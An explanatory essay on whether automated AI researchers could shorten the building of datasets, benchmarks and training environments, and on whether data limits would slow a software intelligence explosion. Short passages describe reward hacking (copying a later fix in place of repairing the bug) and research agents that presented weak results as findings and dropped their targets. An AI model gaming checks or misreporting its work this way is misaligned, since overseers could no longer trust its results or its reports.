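# Whether automated AI researchers could speed up the building of datasets and benchmarks

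## What goes into a dataset or a benchmark

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as web pages, recorded work or solved problems, that an AI model trains on. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers, so that developers can compare models. Teams of people have usually needed months or years to build a good dataset or benchmark.

That may change if AI takes over AI research. An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher without step-by-step direction. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI already has a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results.

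Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by better algorithms and data on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The research group Forethought set out the reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): AI researchers improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, and the loop may speed up with each turn. Forethought counts better data as part of software, so the forecast depends partly on how long data takes to build. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson adds that much of the measured progress in algorithms may be progress in data quality. If so, extending that trend into a takeoff assumes that data quality will keep improving at a similar pace.

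### Four things to build

The pretraining corpus, the text a model learns to predict in the first stage of training, is by far the largest of these products. The Allen Institute for AI built one called Dolma 3 for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a final mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, and removing duplicates at one step cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A corpus this size is too large for people to read, so they write and tune filters that programs apply.

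Datasets of expert demonstrations are far smaller and cost far more per item. They record a skilled person doing a task well so that a model can learn to imitate the steps. For example, El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers on OpenAI's Project Mercury were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build the matching financial spreadsheets for deals such as restructurings and stock market listings. Each banker was to submit one spreadsheet a week. A reviewer commented on it, and the banker fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

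A training environment consists of a task, the setting in which a model attempts it, and a check that scores the attempt. Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, describe a software project saved at a point when some of its tests fail. The model has to fix the bug, and the check reruns the tests. Another environment is a copy of the Airbnb website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a particular city on particular dates. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

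*GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from professional jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the work a professional would hand over. Experts matched the requests to O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations and their duties, so that the set would cover each occupation broadly.

These categories overlap in practice. Barber and Denain found that developers can use one environment to train a model, to benchmark it, or to produce successful attempts as demonstrations for another model. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

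### The stages of construction

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models know about the foundations of early reading, has an unusually explicit plan of work. Models review the source documents on a language, list the facts that a question could test, merge them into a single map of the language, draft questions against the map and run a first quality check. Human experts do the final review. The other products need different materials, but their builders go through much the same stages. They decide what they want, collect or generate items, label them, check them, and test whether the result is useful.

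Deciding what to build starts with what current models lack. Davidson, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the same data is needed), quality (the same skills need to be performed better) and coverage (the data doesn't show some skills at all). Project Mercury addresses a shortage of coverage if a company's existing data contains finished spreadsheets but nothing on how an analyst builds one. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortage for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. These agents failed about 60% of tasks in professional desktop programs, and the largest open dataset contained only still screenshots, equal to less than 20 hours of video.

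In one project, annotators made up more than 10,000 tasks of the kind they would do at work, in 87 programs, and carried them out while software recorded the screen and every click. This produced about 55 hours of video, or some 20 seconds per task. Builders can also have a model generate training data instead of recording it from people or the world. Researchers call this synthetic data.

Labelling took much longer than recording. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the same demonstrations to build a dataset for teaching models to find the right button on a screen. Annotators drew a box around every visible element in 56,000 screenshots and named it, producing 3.56 million labels, or roughly 350 per task. Each task took 60 to 90 minutes of paid work on average, from inventing it to the last quality check. Across 10,000 tasks,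 that comes to between 10,000 and 15,000 hours of work for 55 hours of video. A pretraining corpus needs almost none of this work, because the next word in the text is the answer.

A gold label is one that builders trust as correct, usually because a careful person wrote it. Builders do much of their checking by comparing cheaper labels with gold labels or with a fresh human judgment. After a model had turned the human labels into written instructions, Feizi and colleagues gave 100 random instructions to three outside annotators. By majority vote, the annotators judged 4% of them wrong. That error rate is tolerable in training data, where correct examples far outnumber wrong ones, but it would be a nuisance in a benchmark where the best models' scores differ by a few points.

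Environments need a check that works without a person present, since the model will make many thousands of attempts. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an output, whether a program, a person or another model. A weak verifier encourages reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the intended task. In the frozen software project, for instance, a model could look through the project's later history and copy the fix a programmer eventually made. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Several described quality control, and managing the people who do it, as harder than finding experts.

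Testing comes last, and it often sends the builders back to an earlier stage. The only sure way to learn whether a corpus is good is to train a model on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents a large web corpus that researchers tested by training more than 70 small models. The models were identical except for their data, and the researchers trained two for each version of the corpus to reduce the effect of chance. The Olmo team also trained test models, with up to a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Models that small score no better than guessing on many tests of mathematics and code, so the team had to find substitute measures that would show a difference.

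Builders also test environments before using them for training. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the training method has nothing to compare, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Builders test a benchmark by running existing models on it. They hope the scores will be spread well apart, clearly above guessing and below saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

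### Labour, compute and waiting

The time that these stages take is of three kinds, and an automated researcher affects them very differently.

Labour is time spent reading, writing, coding or judging. The 10,000 to 15,000 hours behind the screen dataset are nearly all labour, and the work is easy to divide. A hundred annotators could have done it in three or four working weeks. AI workers divide labour further. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports the hours spent on CropChat, a benchmark of 242 programming tasks that AI agents made from sessions in which people had built software with AI. The agents did 427.7 hours of work, including the effort spent on 96 candidate tasks that failed the checks, but about ten ran at once, so the work took 44 hours to complete. That is under two hours of agent work per finished task, compared with more than 40 hours of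 a project maintainer's time per task for FrontierCode, a benchmark that people wrote.

Compute is the chip time needed to generate text or run a test. The FineWeb models used an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs), a common AI chip. A cluster of 1,024 such chips, the size that trained Olmo 3, would take a little over three days to do that much work. A group with 64 chips would need more than seven weeks, however many researchers it employed. The final training run takes even more compute. Ettinger and colleagues counted about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips from the start of training to the evaluation of their first finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, not including the research that produced the recipe.

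Published construction times often omit part of the work. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system in which agents build question sets about physical scenes for testing robot-like AI, takes on average 86 minutes per 10,000 questions. That excludes running the models under test and the quality assessment, for which the builders used four judges.

Waiting is calendar time that passes because the next step depends on something unfinished, often a person's work. If the hundred bankers of OpenAI's Project Mercury each deliver one spreadsheet a week, they need nearly two years to produce 10,000 demonstrations. OpenAI could hire more bankers, and its hiring process is already quick, with a 20-minute chatbot interview followed by two tests. But a researcher who thinks fifty times faster does not make any banker finish sooner. Waiting also builds up when steps have to happen in sequence. Each GDPval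 task went through five human reviews on average, and its writers revised it between rounds. If each round took a week, five rounds would take five weeks, however many reviewers were available. Experiments also have to wait for one another when the result of one decides what the next should be.

More or faster AI workers therefore directly affect only labour, but they can indirectly reduce the other inputs in two ways. First, they can use those inputs more efficiently. A better researcher might learn from 20 test models what others learn from 70, or notice a failing run before it wastes a day. (The Olmo team lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability.) Second, AI labour can replace waiting for people. If a model can build the spreadsheet as well as the banker does, nobody has to wait for the banker. This substitution could save far more time, but people also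 disagree about it most, because it works only if models learn as much from the AI-built spreadsheet as from the banker's.

AI labour also uses computing power. The agents that built CropChat's 242 tasks read 4.4 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them cached from earlier steps, and wrote 41 million. If the stock of chips is fixed, this work leaves less computing power for experiments. Forethought's 2025 report names the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion as fixed computing power, which limits experiments, and the months it can take to train each new model, though it finds plausible ways around both.

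OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own laboratory, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck. It also expects that compute may matter more as other limits ease. To track its researchers' use of agents, the company borrowed a scheme from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. The scheme divides AI research into six categories and more than 60 tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A single rating for "building datasets" would hide most of what matters here, because that work includes both drafting a question and waiting for an expert to answer it.

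For corpora, demonstrations, environments and benchmarks separately, we need to ask which stages automated AI researchers would shorten, by how much, and what would then set the pace. A stage that cannot be sped up limits the total time saved, however fast the others become.

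## The view that AI researchers would remove most of the delay

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think that automated researchers would make most of their own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on the dispute, describes the sequence they expect. AI would automate its own research first, because programs can check code and the experts are close at hand. Within a few months, it would generate the data and environments for the next models and find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. It would then need only a little human data in each new field, mostly to confirm that the algorithm works there.

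Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, made a detailed case for this view in the September 2026 article on data bottlenecks. He found two data shortages that would slow a software intelligence explosion, but none that would stop it from speeding up.

### Three shortages in three phases

Davidson considers quantity, quality and coverage separately in each of three phases. In the first, AI keeps improving much as it does now, largely through bigger training runs, until it matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside the data centres, though AI may improve much more slowly at jobs unrelated to research. In the third, AI is widely deployed and learns thousands of particular jobs from data about them. He expects the phases to overlap.

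| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | May require new data for many research tasks, if skills learned in reinforcement learning carry over poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above the level of the best human data | New techniques make human-written data less useful |
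| Wide deployment | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | Missing for most jobs at first, but AI learns as efficiently as people and soon automates most work in competitive industries |

Davidson defines the start of the explosion as the point when AI reaches parity with people at AI research. A company could then make a year's worth of progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2025, as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Using both together might give it ten times the research labour. If labour accounts for about half of software progress and compute for the rest, ten times the labour makes software progress roughly three times (√10) faster, and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast. Davidson calls these numbers very rough. He measures his slowdowns from this higher speed, so data could hold AI progress back and still leave it faster than today.

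### Why data might matter little

Davidson argues that an explosion in software progress does not need a growing supply of data, because forecasts of one extend a trend in which developers reach the same ability with less compute and less data. A critic could reply that researchers found those improvements by running more and more experiments, but Davidson answers that more experiments need more compute and can all reuse the same data. Data could hardly grow tenfold each year on a fixed stock of chips anyway. Davidson allows for one jump in the amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a score, and scoring every step would give it much more to learn from.

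The evidence for this trend is stronger for compute than for data. Forethought's 2025 report estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, based mostly on studies of the compute or money needed to reach a given level of performance. The report also cites a study of how much data AI systems needed to learn Atari games, which found that efficiency doubled only every 10 to 18 months. Davidson is unsure how much better language models have become at learning from each token, and they still train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The trend may also depend on better data, even if it doesn't require more data.

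Davidson next argues that AI could learn jobs outside the data centre because methods for training networks carry over well to new fields, even though the trained networks carry over poorly. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that Google DeepMind used for chess, also mastered Go once it had trained on Go. His other examples are the transformer, a network design that researchers developed for language and later used for images, sound and robot control, and the human brain, which evolved among hunters and can cope with string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop a learning method on some digital tasks and then, unlike evolution, test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or the game World of Warcraft, and revise it until it worked on all of them and on a few real jobs.

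These examples only partly support Davidson's argument, because a method can work in a new field and still require a great deal of data from that field. Chess and Go have exact rules, so AlphaZero needed only compute to play against itself millions of times. The transformer also worked on images, but developers still had to assemble huge image datasets. To shorten the building of datasets, a method must both work in new fields and learn from little data. Among Davidson's examples, only the human brain clearly does both. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, as the publication Transformer points out. Davidson sees several ways AI could gain this ability, including better training algorithms, synthetic data, and models that learn on the job from the information they are given, without any change to their weights. He expects some combination to work, because an intelligence explosion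 would compress many years of research into one and companies would badly want the result.

If AI learned that efficiently, recording a thousand people in each job for four months would, by Davidson's arithmetic, supply about 300 years of experience. He worries more that companies would refuse to share their data. An AI company could offer a high price, or a model that works only for the firm that supplied the data, but he gives an example in which the deal fails. Three firms split a sandwich industry's profit of $3 a year equally. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the firm that held out now controls the scarce part and takes $4, which leaves the sellers with less than they had before. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better to hold out. Davidson doesn't know how realistic the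 example is. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

For the explosion itself, he relies on AI companies owning the workplace in question. If a model is bad at some part of AI research, the company can watch it fail, work out why, and have other AI systems spend a long time writing demonstrations, tests and environments for that skill. Human experts could help until fairly late in the explosion. Much of the work is also easy to check, because code either runs or doesn't. Transformer quotes Davidson's expectation that "The market economy will find a way," and reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

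However, recording research is easier than judging it. A company can record every experiment its researchers choose to run, but it may learn only months later whether a choice was good, and then it has one example. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter made a related objection. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI may have to learn from as little data as a person does before any intelligence explosion can start. Davidson's article partly answers this. At parity, he expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. Without people, AI would rely on constant testing and a huge amount of thinking, which would slow it down, but its advantages elsewhere could outweigh this.

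### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data that a company can easily draw from human experts and the things they have built. A recording of an expert designing a machine-learning experiment is at the ceiling, and so is an environment where a model has to rebuild a complex program that people wrote. An undergraduate's demonstrations are below it. Davidson admits that the concept is vague, and some data is hard to place. If an expert sets a problem that they can't solve but whose answer they can check, a model's successful attempt would be above the ceiling.

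Nearly all past improvement in data took place below the ceiling of existing human skill. Filters remove text far below that ceiling, and rephrasing produces more text close to it. Project Mercury's bankers and the startups that make environments out of real software bring the data closer still. All of these methods copy skill that already exists in somebody's head or in a finished product, so they can't raise the data above the ceiling. To go higher, an AI would have to think about a task long enough to produce a better demonstration than any it had seen, and its developers would then train a successor to do as well in less time. Researchers call the repetition of this process iterated distillation and amplification.

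When building a dataset, a company above the ceiling would therefore have to wait for chips, whereas OpenAI has to wait for its bankers, who can build a good spreadsheet without days of extra thought. The stock of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson doesn't think data quality would stop improving, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He also suggests that the effect may be small, because data in many areas has been getting close to the ceiling for some time and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a company whose data is only close to the ceiling can still hire better experts.

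### The paradigm tax

At parity, Davidson expects AI to be far ahead of people in numbers, speed and knowledge, but behind them in how much it can learn from a few examples. It would make up for this by learning from human material on today's methods, including millions of posts, billions of lines of code, and environments built up over years. But its own discoveries would make that material out of date. These might include techniques as important as the transformer, better programming languages, and new ways of organising research, all without human-written tutorials. AI would be worse at using the new techniques than the old ones, and might fall below parity. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax.

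Davidson thinks that having AI write up each discovery and add it to the next model's training data would help less than one might expect. Today's models learned about transformers from a vast number of blog posts, forum answers and programs that used the idea in different settings, rather than from the original paper. AI would have to write a similarly broad corpus for each new technique, and he adds that models often learn less from model-written text than from human text. Companies could reduce the amount of text needed by using algorithms that learn from less data, or they could skip some promising techniques, though skipping them would also slow progress.

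The tax therefore amounts to building another dataset. Automated researchers are well placed to do this, because the work consists of labour and compute, and there is no human expert in the new technique to wait for. AIs might eventually even have an advantage over people in learning new techniques. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with the point that human researchers have to learn new methods too, and none of them can have ten years' experience of something invented last month. Thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once.

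### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax made the explosion take more than twice as long, though he gives no calculation to support this judgement. He does argue that they would not stop the explosion from accelerating. In a note to the Forethought article, he supposes that AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a handicap, those steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months, which is longer, but progress would still speed up.

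The arithmetic is right as long as the delay lengthens every step by the same factor. Suppose the steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. But if the factor doubles at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step takes 18 months and there is no acceleration. A delay can also be a fixed amount of time, such as six months to collect data from people, however fast the AI is. The steps then keep getting shorter but never fall below six months.

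| Step | No handicap | 1.5 times as long at every step | Six months added to every step | Handicap doubles at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.75 | 46.5 | 72 |

All three handicaps have the same effect at step 1, so a forecaster who saw only that step take 18 months could not tell which one applied. Only the constant handicap keeps the total over four steps within Davidson's factor of two.

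Suppose that, without the handicap, each step would take a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, and that the handicap grows by a factor *k* at every step. Each step then takes *qk* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *k* is less than 1/*q*. For example, if *q* is 1/2, *k* must be less than 2.

The models that predict an explosion usually leave less room. In the toy model of Forethought's 2025 report, AI systems write research papers, and a certain number of papers doubles the number of systems that the same chips can run. One system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, hence two months. If the next doubling takes three papers, two systems finish it in 1.5 months, and each step takes three-quarters as long as the last. A handicap that grew by a third at every step would cancel that. (If the next doubling takes six papers, it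 lasts three months, and progress slows down without any handicap.)

Outside the toy model, the report uses *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Each doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), while the available AI labour doubles, so *q* = 2^(1/*r* − 1). Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, which makes *q* about 0.82. On that estimate, the acceleration would end if the handicap grew by more than about 22% with each doubling of software. At 2.4, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit is about 50%. At 0.8, the bottom of the range, there is no acceleration even without a handicap.

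Davidson argues that the handicap wouldn't grow. Once AI is above the ceiling, no improvement can draw on the stock of human data, so the lack of it slows every improvement alike. He makes the same argument about the paradigm tax, because every new paradigm starts without a corpus. Elsewhere he treats the tax as a one-time handicap that disappears once AI learns to learn from less data. Both versions are compatible with acceleration.

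This deals with the loss of the human stock, but replacing it could still get harder. An AI might need an hour of thought to write a demonstration slightly better than the best human one, and a thousand hours to write one that is far better. Checking might also take more effort as the work moves beyond what any person can judge. The forecasts already include diminishing returns, but researchers estimated those returns while there was still human data to copy. If the difficulty of improving data rises faster above the ceiling, the true *r* is lower than the estimates and the handicap grows. Davidson also describes a model in which the estimates are too low. Improving data may get gradually harder as it approaches the ceiling, so the measured trend already includes a small slowdown every year, which ends once AI passes the ceiling. He leans towards the simpler model, in which a single extra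 handicap begins at the ceiling.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some algorithms help only in larger training runs, so estimates of *r* made while compute was growing are too high for a period when compute is constant. He suggests measuring new algorithms at the previous year's scale, and thinks the correction would probably be small. A company could test the data argument in a similar way by freezing its stock of human data, letting AI systems improve the data from there, and measuring how much compute and labour each further gain in ability took. If those amounts rose no faster than the usual diminishing returns would predict, that would support Davidson's claim that the handicap is constant. The company would also have to record how much calendar time it spent waiting for people or for experiments in the world,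 because a wait that stayed the same length while other work sped up would be a growing handicap.

### The delay before the explosion

All of this concerns what happens after AI has matched people at AI research. Davidson concedes that the need for data might significantly delay AI reaching that point, although he has studied the period before it least. AI companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates research taste. If models still generalise poorly from reinforcement learning, companies may have to build data for most parts of AI research, one kind of task at a time. People would still have to do a large share of that work until AI matches them.

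The evidence on this phase has changed since September. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises what METR, which evaluates AI systems, found when it examined Anthropic's internal research data. AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and is approaching more quickly. He changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, which he writes "could still go either way".

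METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would take effect in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. Outsiders cannot check whether METR considered data as a possible limit, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The speed-up happened while Anthropic could still pay people for demonstrations and environments, so it is evidence about the approach to parity but provides little evidence about what happens above the human-quality ceiling.

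## The view that data would still take years

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that collecting data would slow even automated researchers down by years. Transformer reports his view that models need data to learn AI research in the first place, and that much of this data doesn't exist. His essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is about what happens after AI matches people at AI research. Reed grants that companies may automate AI research but denies that the resulting AI would soon be good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI confined to a data centre to score higher and higher on its own tests without getting much better at anything outside.

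### Skills that nobody has written down

Reed argues that models get good at what they have a chance to practise. He cites an account by Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure of a leading model. He says that if reinforcement learning taught general skill, companies would have shown it by now.

For most work, the available text describes the task without recording how anyone did it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training on text about other kinds of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, models have read plenty of strategy advice for the card game Dominion and can write more of it, but training on such text rewards advice that looks good, whether or not it helps a player win.

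Reed suggests asking how good AI would be at coding, with today's talent and chips, if the Internet had never existed. He guesses that catching up would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and that most other kinds of work are in this position now. Davidson proposes recording a thousand people in each job for four months, which comes to about 700,000 working hours per job. Even ten billion hours is about 14,000 times that. Most of the difference arises because Reed has in mind models that learn as today's do, while Davidson has in mind an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, which nobody has built.

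Reed replies that efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data. But someone could start recording that data, and he accepts that an AI company might build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks progress would then depend on how fast the company could do things in the physical economy.

### Cameras in a chip factory

Reed's example in Transformer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, describing the job aloud while doing it, and answering questions whenever the AI has a problem. Reed suspects that developers would need months of this data to begin, that the first round wouldn't work, and that they would need more time to learn how to use this unfamiliar kind of data. He expects delays like these to add up to several years.

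The first round could fail because a camera records what an engineer does but not the settings she considered and rejected. Her narration fills that gap only where she knows why she acted. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their list includes metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), episodic memory and abductive reasoning (finding the likeliest explanation). The paper proposes a research programme and doesn't test whether a model could learn these functions from recordings.

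How long the rounds take depends on which parts AI can shorten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round needs four months of recording and two months to train a model and find out what was missing. Four rounds then take two years. If automated researchers cut the two months to a week, four rounds still take about 17 months. If each round also needed only a week of recording, the total would be about two months.

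Davidson's reply therefore depends on an AI that learns efficiently. In the Forethought article, he says such an AI could learn from messy data, as people do. He expects it to learn skills specific to one role more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

Another reply needs no new algorithm. An AI company could get through a software intelligence explosion without knowing how to run a chip factory, because it would be using the chips it already has. TSMC better illustrates the delay in spreading AI through the economy afterwards. Most of the other skills that Reed lists as part of AI research, such as writing clean code, designing experiments and running large clusters, leave records on the company's own computers. Reed's essay makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. That exception doesn't clearly extend to research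 taste or to inventing new paradigms, which Reed thinks even a very good automated researcher would be bad at. Some of the data also depends on studies nobody has run yet, so the company has no record of it.

### The circularity argument

If recording is slow, a company might have models generate the practice data instead. Sceptics answer with an argument that Transformer calls a catch-22:

1. To generate faithful data about a setting, a model has to predict how the setting will respond to what someone does in it.
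2. Current models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to predict this.
3. They won't understand those settings well enough until they have data from them.

So models can't produce the data they most need. Sceptics cite self-driving cars, which took decades to develop despite heavy use of simulation.

Reed gives two reasons why a cleverer AI would still be stuck. First, an AI that can't see real results can't tell whether its new training method has improved a skill. He cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that customers reveal what they want through what they buy. Before a product is on sale, that information doesn't exist anywhere, and a simulated market contains only the simulator's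 guesses. Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He plans for weeks before each game, but by about the fifth minute his plan no longer predicts anything.

Step 2 is the weak point of the argument, because understanding isn't all or nothing. A model with a partly correct picture of a setting can generate practice tasks, try what it has learned on a few real cases, and correct the picture. Davidson expects AI to build virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from the Internet, paid experts, and companies that use AI. With code, missing information is hardly a problem because running the program supplies it at once. In other fields, this method is fast only if a few real cases are enough, and with today's algorithms they usually aren't.

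Reed's point about markets is harder to answer, but it applies to people too. A new restaurant owner can't know in advance what the neighbourhood will eat, and finds out by opening. Reed's point is a good reason to think AI would have to try things in the real economy, but a weaker reason to think it would need more tries than a person.

### Experts in every field

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expects companies to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (demonstrations) in every field and skill. He sees reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because it picks out a model's good attempts to train on. If a model never succeeds, there are no good attempts to pick, so in his view developers first need experts to show it how. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds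 of experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Data companies have advertised for people to convert old documents into polished Word files.

Some people hope that larger models will need less data. Patel answers them with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. It splits a model's prediction error *L* into a fixed part and two parts that shrink as the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* grow:

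*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

If a model that divides its compute optimally between *N* and *D* were given infinitely many parameters, the middle term would disappear, and the model could reach the same error with less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the exponents that DeepMind found, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, this factor is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of roughly 10. He estimates that the gap in data efficiency between models and people is between a thousandfold and a millionfold, so size alone can't close it.

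Patel concedes that companies may not need to close the gap for common office work, because they can spend enormous amounts on training once and recover the cost over billions of sessions. Experts in different fields can also work at the same time, so covering more fields adds more cost than time. Neither argument depends on a better algorithm. The wait is longest in fields with few experts, and one builder of environments told Transformer that this applies to attacking AI systems.

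Patel says that for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, AI companies are counting on automated researchers to solve the problem of sample efficiency (how much a learner gets out of each example). He leaves open whether AIs that learn inefficiently could solve it.

Davidson takes human learning as proof that an efficient algorithm is possible. The blogger Dynomight doubts that AI developers can avoid running out of data by copying how people learn. One reason for doubt is that people may inherit the results of billions of years of evolution, which would make the comparison with a new model unfair. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored a trained network in the genome and more likely found good settings and goals for learning. If Patel is right, this helps Davidson's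 case because researchers would be looking for something compact, though that would not necessarily make it quick to find.

### Long tasks

Some critics of forecasts of fast progress think data will be scarcest for long tasks. An automated researcher has to carry a project through for months, remembering which experiments failed and why the plan changed. Published papers report the outcome but omit most of this history. A thousand hours of expert work can produce a thousand one-hour demonstrations or one six-month project, and recording more projects in parallel doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Models can't produce these records themselves because they can't yet carry out long projects.

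One argument against this view is that models have been handling longer and longer tasks. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that in 2022 AI systems could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and in 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four to five months. Such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need a large stock of records at each length before they can work at that length, though companies may have collected such records privately. At the same pace, AI would reach thousand-hour projects in about two and a half years. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

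AI companies also have years of their own code histories, experiment logs and staff discussions, which cover many long projects from start to finish. This reply and the trend hold with today's algorithms. However, the tasks used to measure such trends mostly have results that a program can score, and much of a research project can't be scored this way.

### Verifiable and open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They only partly agree with Reed, since they expect AI to keep improving quickly and the main delay to come from human and organisational change. But the chasm matters for data, because a company can't cheaply generate and score practice tasks for work that no program can check.

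Much of their evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the main research question from each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

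Some of the agents' failures involved data. They proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then tested them on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They also managed time badly, as one would expect from the argument about long tasks. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

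Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. For one of the papers, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the software doesn't explain them.

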